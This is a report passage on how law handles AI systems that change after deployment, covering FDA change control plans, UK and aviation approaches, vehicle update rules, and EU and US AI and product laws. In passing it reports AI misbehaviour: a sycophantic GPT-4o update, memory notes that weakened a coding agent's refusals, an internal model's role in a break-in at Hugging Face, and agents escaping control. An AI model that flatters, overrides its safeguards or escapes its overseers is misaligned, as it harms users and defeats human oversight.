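The impact assessment has to cover how one change affects another. In the robot's case, a new detector that detects people slightly later might be acceptable at 1.1 metres per second but not at 1.3. Assessing each change separately would miss this.

A device generally becomes illegal to sell if its maker departs from the plan, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for authorities that want to adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The EU's AI Act has a comparable exception for changes fixed in advance.

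### What a plan cannot include

By law, a change made under a plan must not alter the device's intended use. A device that the FDA cleared as equivalent to another must also remain equivalent. The FDA considers most changes to the stated patients and conditions too difficult to judge in advance, although it may accept a few, such as use with an additional component. It wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, so a plan to "improve the model as data arrive" would be too vague.

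The guidance includes an invented example of software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan for this software allows the maker to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the new version detects almost as many emergencies as the original. If the new version passes, the maker updates the instructions, informs users and releases it.

In a variation on the example, retraining also gives the model an unplanned ability to predict instability before it begins. The maker needs a new application before offering prediction as a use of the device, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. In a third example, the plan for software that recommends ventilator settings covers the change, but the maker also needs a new application because it has to judge the model's answers against a different reference from the one in its protocol.

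The US guidance covers devices that change themselves through "continuous learning", in which software implements the changes, as well as updates that need human action. It also allows different changes at different hospitals if the plan specifies the local conditions that justify them. The FDA regards automatic changes as more complex and recommends that makers discuss them with the agency before applying. It also suggests that makers set boundaries on these changes, but does not specify how wide the boundaries may be.

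### One device that changed under its plan

Fibresolve is software that examines chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that doctors find hard to distinguish from more than 200 related diseases. The FDA authorised it with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes its update to version 2. The team includes staff of IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve.

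Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). It combines the two models' results, or uses version 1 alone if the breathing measurement is missing. The FDA's guidance gives age as an example of a new input that a plan may allow.

The new version had to meet the original targets of sensitivity above 30 per cent and specificity above 80 per cent. The researchers also had to show that neither measure had fallen by as much as ten percentage points. They ran both versions on the same 300 patients, none of whom had supplied training data.

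| Result | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without the disease whom it cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

Version 2 passed. Its true effect on sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so the test supports the claim that the update did no serious damage, but not that it was an improvement. The permitted loss was large, since a fall of five points, or about four of these 83 patients, would have been within the margin.

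Both versions identified only 11.8 per cent of cases among patients whose lungs still worked well. The plan required comparing the new version's performance in each subgroup with the previous version's. This requirement can show whether an update has made the device worse for a group, but it does not oblige the maker to improve the device for a group it already serves badly.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe the plan as having two main parts, the description and the protocol, which they call by older names. They do not list an impact assessment. Their study compares the software's answers with known diagnoses but does not measure how doctors responded to the new answers, for example whether more patients had a surgical lung biopsy, which carries its own risks.

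Most AI devices have no such plan. Of the 168 that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7 per cent) had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. More than half of those 28 were in radiology. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans only in December 2024, so the share may have risen since.

At most 28 of the 168 devices could have had permission to make significant changes to themselves when the FDA authorised them, because a device needs a plan before it can do so. Far fewer are likely to learn continually in use. Fibresolve, for example, has a plan, but people developed its new version and tested it before release.

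### Britain's proposed learner stage

In the UK, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) recommended on 10 September that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) introduce staged authorisations for new AI models. The MHRA, which regulates medical devices, had set up the Commission to advise the government. The government's announcement, *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, compares staged authorisations to the L-plates on a learner driver's car.

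The National Commission into the Regulation of AI argues that existing rules mostly suit products that an authority can reliably assess at one point in time. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports the Commission's view that AI products may change rapidly and depend on the data, people and organisations around them. The Commission recommends continuous monitoring in real use, public access to safety information and stronger powers to protect patients, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*.

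A learner driver's L-plate warns other people on the road as well as restricting the driver. A hospital could likewise tell staff and patients that a system is new and whom to call if it goes wrong. But unlike a driver who has passed the test, a program can be mostly replaced overnight by an update, so a staged scheme needs a rule about which changes return a product to the learner stage.

These are recommendations and not law. The government said that it would respond to them separately.

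### Why aviation prefers models that stay fixed

Aviation authorities classify changes to an approved design by their effect on airworthiness, and a major change needs a more demanding approval than a minor one. This works when engineers retrain a model on the ground and submit it as a new version, but not when a model changes itself during a flight, because nobody has examined the changed model.

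The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning, published the same year, covered only models trained before approval and left models that keep learning in service for later work. Neither document gave manufacturers a settled way to get approval for an aircraft system that learns in flight.

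This caution is reasonable for a model whose possible changes nobody can list. An aircraft may have no safe way to stop, and a flight can end before anyone notices the new behaviour is worse. Engineers can still use flight data to train the next version, which keeps some of the benefits of adaptation.

However, this dividing line is crude. It restricts even a system that only learns to choose among settings already shown to be safe, which would be Type I in Diemert and Weber's classification. Yet a rule about machine learning would not have covered the X-15's MH-96 controller.

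### Software updates and automated driving

Cars already receive software updates over the air. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, governs these updates in the countries that apply it. The United States does not apply it and leaves manufacturers to certify their own vehicles.

Under the regulation, an authority first audits the maker's software update management system, meaning its procedures for planning, testing, recording and delivering updates. The resulting certificate lasts for up to three years. For each update, the maker then has to work out:

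- which vehicles will receive it and whether it is compatible with their other software and hardware;
- whether it affects any system that an authority has approved;
- whether it affects anything else that the vehicle needs for safe operation, or adds or alters a function.

If an update affects an approved vehicle system's compliance, the maker must return to the authority before releasing it. If installation fails, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state.

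The FDA approves particular changes and the tests for them, whereas under this regulation the authority approves the process a maker uses to decide which changes need approval. That suits a maker who releases many updates, but it relies heavily on the maker to classify them correctly. Under similar rules, the hospital robot's maker would send the supplier's overnight update to the obstacle detector back to the authority only if the maker recognised that it affected an approved function. A maker who looked only at the detector's average accuracy might decide that it did not.

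Rules for automated driving add checks after release. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant attention from the driver, requires them to pose no unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require makers to monitor vehicles in service, report certain safety-critical events within a month and submit yearly reports. The UN's vehicle forum scheduled a broader regulation on automated driving for adoption in June 2026. The draft regulation combined an audit of the maker's safety management, a safety case, tests, and in-service monitoring and reporting.

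Monitoring can reveal rare failures because a fleet encounters far more situations than any trial. It is also the only one of these checks that can find harm from a change that the maker wrongly classified as unimportant. But, as with a staged release, it can find harm only after somebody has been exposed to it.

### Do these rules protect bystanders?

The rules for automated driving protect bystanders most directly, because they explicitly cover other road users as well as the people in the car, but they mainly address collisions and dangerous behaviour. If automated cars made a street so unpleasant that elderly people stopped crossing it, the reports might show fewer dangerous encounters. The same problem arises when patients stop practising in the hospital corridor.

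Approval rules can cover less obvious harms, such as aircraft noise. Under US rules, a voluntary design change that may make an aircraft noisier is an "acoustical change", which triggers noise requirements for many types of aircraft. This protects people who live near airports, whether or not they fly. The rule works because its drafters identified the harm, chose a way to measure it and made that measurement part of approving changes. Regulators could do the same for the distance a robot keeps from people in a corridor.

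The FDA takes a narrower approach. It cites a definition of harm that covers injury to people in general, which could include bystanders. But its recommended tests concern how the device performs for its intended patients, and the impact assessment covers effects on the device's other software and hardware. The assessment does not specifically cover patients who are not using the device, or other suppliers' systems in the same hospital.

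That gap could matter for the intensive-care alarm. If an update detected more emergencies but doubled the false alarms, nurses would spend more time at the monitored beds and less with other patients. A plan that limits false alarms happens to protect those other patients, but one that measured only detection would not.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), asks the FDA to count the harm when software sends people for care they do not need, as well as when it fails to send people who do need it. The Chamber notes that both errors affect the health system. Sending people for unneeded care can lengthen the wait for patients who have never used the software.

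### Objections from industry and patient safety

The Chamber was responding to a discussion paper on generative AI that the FDA (2026) published in August. The paper proposes judging a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber supports this in principle but fears abrupt boundaries, where a small difference between two devices leads to very different obligations. Companies might then design products to stay just inside a category instead of making them safer. The Chamber wants clear criteria, worked examples and requirements that increase gradually with risk.

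The same incentive exists under a change control plan, because a change just outside the plan may need a full application while one just inside needs none. Every approval system must have a boundary somewhere, but one based on measured effects, such as braking distance or missed diagnoses, is harder to exploit than one based on how a maker describes its product. The FDA also lets makers ask for its opinion on a proposed plan before they apply, which reduces uncertainty but adds work.

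Changes to generative AI devices are harder to approve in advance. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that such devices may change through updates to the underlying model. If another company supplies that model, the device's maker may be unable to describe the next version or explain its behaviour. The maker could keep using the old version until it had tested the new one, but only if the supplier still offered the old one. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, so no maker has yet had to solve this problem for an authorised product.

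Critics concerned with patient safety worry instead that the rules require too little. The MHRA's call for evidence for the UK Commission drew 761 responses, and 73 per cent disagreed that the current framework was sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The respondents were not a random sample, so the figure shows discontent among people interested in the subject, not how often devices cause harm.

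A weakness of the US plan is that the maker tests its own changes. The FDA does not intend to reassess whether changes made under an approved plan were adequate, even when the maker later submits another application. However, the agency has already reviewed the tests and pass marks, the maker must keep the evidence, and breaking the plan has legal consequences. These safeguards are good when the tests measure the harm that matters, but much weaker when an update causes a harm that no test covers, as happened with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

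Monitoring and rollback could limit such harm. Under the December 2024 guidance, makers should monitor safety as they introduce changes, but they need only consider whether to allow rollback and whether users can refuse an update. By contrast, the model text requires either a return to the last assessed version or a stop after a failed assessment.

Outsiders also have limited ability to check a maker's results. The FDA recommends that public documents summarise the planned changes, the tests and how users will learn of updates, but makers may withhold trade secrets. IMVARIA's published study of Fibresolve gives detailed results for both versions, but the full design and training procedure remain proprietary. A hospital can still run a new version on its own past cases before relying on it, to check whether the maker's results hold for its patients.

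## What do product law and frontier AI law require after a system changes?

No authority approves changes to the hospital's delivery robot in advance, because it is not a medical device, an aircraft or a car. The same is true of most adaptive systems. Their makers' duties after a change come from general product law, which the European Union has rewritten with learning systems in mind, and from newer laws on the most powerful AI models.

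### How the EU AI Act treats a changed system

The AI Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs and that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". This wording is from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Adaptiveness is therefore optional, so a locked model can be an AI system. A device that adapts by a fixed rule written by people, such as the X-15's MH-96 controller, would probably not qualify.

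The Act's main safety duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used for listed purposes such as recruitment and AI with a safety role in certain regulated products. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or has it developed and markets it, must complete a conformity assessment before release. This checks the system against requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. A later change is a substantial modification, and requires a new assessment, if it meets two conditions:

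- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment;
- it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider had it assessed.

Anyone who makes such a change, including a customer, takes on the provider's duties. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper from a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gives the example of a retailer that buys software to rank job applicants. If the retailer also uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates, it has probably made a substantial modification. It is less clear whether changing only the scoring weights through the vendor's settings page would count, because this leaves the code and training data unchanged but may affect who gets an interview.

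Under Article 43(4) of the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. *Recital 128* describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". This exemption resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plan, but the Act does not say how specific the advance description must be. CERRE points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad description could exempt almost any later change, unless assessors insist on evidence for the whole range of changes it covers.

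The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This could apply to a robot whose log undercounts patients on crutches because its speed has driven them away. The requirement fits less well when a forecast is accurate but harmful, as with the screen that doubled the wait for medicines in the hospital illustration.

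Providers must run a post-market monitoring system, which collects and reviews experience from use to identify any need for corrective action. Article 72 requires this monitoring to include, where relevant, an analysis of how the provider's AI system interacts with other AI systems.

### What applies now and what the EU postponed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The table shows the legal position in early December 2026.

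| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Act: duties for general-purpose AI models | In force since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act: high-risk uses such as recruitment and education | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Postponed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |
| Product Liability Directive | Applies from 9 December 2026 |
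| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| Extra machinery requirements for high-risk AI | Must apply by 2 August 2028 |

In practice, providers do not yet have to carry out new assessments or post-market monitoring, because the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. It did not postpone the articles that set out these duties, but they depend on that classification.

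Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin will be exempt from them until their design changes significantly. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit before then, it can keep selling the same type and model without complying. This gives companies a reason to release products early and to describe later changes as minor. High-risk systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they never change.

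### Machines that change their own behaviour

The Omnibus also stopped most of the AI Act from applying directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), that reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, logs, monitoring and incident reports, among others. The older Machinery Directive, which has no specific rules for machines that learn, applies until 20 January 2027.

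The Machinery Regulation already has its own rules for "self-evolving behaviour". The maker's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour develops in ways the maker intends. Annex III then sets requirements for control systems:

- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- The maker must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning.
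- The system must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, which are kept for a year, and must log new versions of safety software for five years.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

These rules require the maker to work out limits before sale, much as Diemert and Weber's classification does for adaptations with known options. They protect anyone in the danger zone around the machine, whether or not they use it. Makers must also consider psychological stress from interacting with the machine, which might cover a patient's fear of the robot.

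The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, states that machine-learning safety components with self-evolving behaviour need an assessment by an outside body. The law's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", so it is debatable whether the term covers a model that learned before sale and is now locked.

The test for a substantial modification is also narrower than the AI Act's. The change must be one the maker did not foresee or plan, and it must create a hazard or increase a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong. A change that makes a machine more dangerous but requires only a warning sign would not qualify.

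### Liability for a product that learns

The Product Liability Directive deals with compensation after an injury, and it treats software as a product. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

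A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider how any ability to learn or acquire new features after sale affects the product. The Directive's recitals state that a maker who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. The hospital robot's maker could not escape liability simply by showing that nobody at the company chose the robot's new speed.

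Under the previous directive, from 1985, makers could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they released the product. The new directive removes this defence where the defect comes from something still within the maker's control, such as an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification. A maker has that control as long as it can supply updates, either itself or through a third party.

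An injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation also expires ten years after release, or 25 years for some injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification, which under the recitals can result from continuous learning, starts a new ten-year period. If a maker released a robot in 2027 and retraining substantially modified it in 2031, an injured person could bring a claim about the modified robot until 2041.

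The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data that the owner does not use professionally. Bystanders can claim as well as users. But patients who merely stop practising in a corridor have no claim under it unless they can show that the lost practice injured them.

### One speed increase, made in two ways

Suppose the hospital bought its robot in February 2027, so both the Machinery Regulation and the new Directive apply. The robot's top speed then rises from 1.1 to 1.3 metres per second. In the first case, the robot's managing system makes the change itself. In the second, the supplier of its speed-control software sends the new limit in an update.

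| Question | The robot changes its own speed | The supplier changes the speed |
|---|---|---|
| What must happen before sale? | The maker must include the change in its risk assessment and set limits on it | The maker has to assess the change only if it foresees or plans it |
| What if the maker planned for 1.3? | The robot may change without a new assessment | The update is not a substantial modification |
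| What if it did not? | The control system should have prevented the change, so the maker has probably sold a machine that breaks the rules | The update may be a substantial modification, and whoever carries it out then takes on the manufacturer's duties |
| What records must exist? | Data on safety-related decisions, for one year | The version of any safety software, for five years |
| Who may have to compensate an injured patient? | The maker, because the ability to learn counts in judging the defect | The maker, if it authorised the update or could control it, and the supplier of the defective software |

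The patient faces the same robot at the same speed whether the robot changed itself or an unplanned update changed it. Legally, what the maker did before the sale matters most when the robot changes itself, whereas after an unplanned update it matters who modified the machine. If the hospital's own engineers installed the update without the maker's agreement, the hospital might legally become the manufacturer.

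The narrow definition could also exclude the update in the second case. If the extra risk required no new guard or protective device, the update would not be a substantial modification, even if the maker had never considered it. The model text would still require the maker and the hospital to assess the update because it could alter the robot's effects on people nearby.

It is also unclear whether the speed-control software would count as a safety component under the AI Act's definition, which also determines which machines the extra requirements for 2028 will cover. The Omnibus excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, but includes any AI whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. Shortening delivery times sounds like optimisation, but the software could injure somebody if it chose a dangerous speed. The maker might avoid the classification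 by fitting a separate limiter that keeps the robot to a safe speed whatever error the software makes.

### Modified frontier models

Laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, focus on rare, very large harms. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments in the report.

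The law doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires the large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is large enough to need a report. Each company therefore sets its own threshold, and outsiders can compare its conduct with that threshold. An update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic might not reach that threshold, and even if it did, a report on catastrophic risk would be unlikely to mention flattery.

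Amendments in 2026 brought New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, close to California's law, and it uses the same trigger. Illinois has a similar law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and others, defends this approach because companies hold much of the expertise and governments need evidence before they can write better rules. It adds that California will have to respond to AI that fully automates AI research, which would make it much more urgent to decide what counts as a modified model.

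Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and those that sign can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, a company that signs must update its safety report when it has reason to believe that the report's case for accepting those risks no longer holds. The code's examples include further training, access to additional tools, more computing power for each answer, and a material change in how people use the model. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, including for models that have not changed.

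The code therefore covers changes that do not alter a model's weights, provided they matter to the systemic risks. But it binds the model's developer, and many changes happen further down the supply chain. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards with far less computing power than that.

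### Colorado's abandoned rules on continued learning

Colorado came closest to requiring impact assessments for changes to everyday AI. Its 2024 law covered systems that help decide matters such as jobs, loans and housing. An organisation using such a system would have had to assess the system's impact every year and within 90 days of an intentional and substantial modification. As in the EU, changes from continued learning did not count if they were determined in advance in the first impact assessment.

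These rules never took effect. The legislature postponed them to June 2026, then replaced the law in May 2026 with SB 26-189, a narrower law on automated decisions that takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops the mandatory impact assessments, along with the exemption for continued learning.

### Changes that the rules may miss

The AI Act's definition of substantial modification can cover changes to an agent's memory, tools or instructions because it concerns changes to a system, not only its model. CERRE suggests that official guidance list added tools, new data sources and revised instructions as changes that may count. It does not list accumulated memory, but saved notes like those that made a coding agent less likely to refuse harmful requests could affect compliance in the same way.

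The larger gap is that most general-purpose agents are not high-risk systems, so they have never had a conformity assessment to compare a change against. An agent may also start doing high-risk work without anyone deciding that it should. For example, an office assistant with access to a company's files and tools might begin to rank job applicants as part of a broader task. The Act makes a company responsible as a provider when it changes a system's intended purpose, but here nobody has deliberately changed that purpose.

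A change to one system can also affect another, even if both are lawful. CERRE describes a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk from surgery, and another uses the estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms after the operation. The first program's provider retrains it under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Its estimates now mean something different, so the second program may miss patients whose condition is getting worse, even though nobody has modified that program. Post-market monitoring should look for such interactions, but it is unclear which provider has to act. The Act also does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider.

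Small updates can add up to a substantial modification even if each one is insubstantial, so CERRE suggests periodically reassessing their combined effect. The model text deals with this by measuring change from the last assessed version. CERRE warns that the extra work has to be weighed against the benefit, and that an overly broad test could discourage companies from improving their systems. The extra work may be limited, because EU guidance on product rules does not require makers to repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect.

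It is also disputed whether the AI Act covers models that nobody outside the company can buy. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that it may. The question became urgent after OpenAI reported that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in a July 2026 break-in at another company, Hugging Face. An internal model may go through many versions before the public sees one, so a duty that began only at release would not cover the earlier changes.

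### The failed liability proposal and the case for existing rules

In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on somebody's fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. This would have helped people whose losses fall outside product liability, such as a job applicant unfairly rejected by a recruitment system. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after member states and industry failed to agree on it.

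The incidents of 2026 renewed interest in the idea. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), said that several members of the European Parliament see gaps in the law when companies' experiments harm other people. One of those members, Brando Benifei, was a lead negotiator on the AI Act.

The Commission replies that existing rules are enough, and its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen repeated this at a summit in Dublin in October. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission points out that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Since August, the Commission's AI Office has been able to ask providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The new Product Liability Directive also provides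 some of what the withdrawn proposal offered, including disclosure of evidence and presumptions that help claimants in cases involving technically complex products.

Product law and frontier AI law deal well with two kinds of harm. If a robot injures somebody after learning a new speed, the injured person will have a much better claim than before. If a frontier model becomes more dangerous, its developer already has to reassess it. Benifei thinks the AI Office has the powers it needs over models on the market but lacks political backing, money and technical expertise. Soares reports that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required on an incident in May, which suggests that enforcement is at least as large a problem as the Act's wording.

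Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the AI Act is product legislation built around putting things on the market, so applying it to models still in testing raises complex questions. He also noted that under the Product Liability Directive, a maker can argue that a product left its control against the maker's will. A court would then have to decide whether it is enough that the company did not want an agent to escape, or if the company must show what it did to prevent the escape.

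Existing rules also do little about non-injury losses from systems that are not high-risk. None of these laws expressly requires the maker or the hospital to ask whether patients still practise in the corridor after the robot's speed increase.
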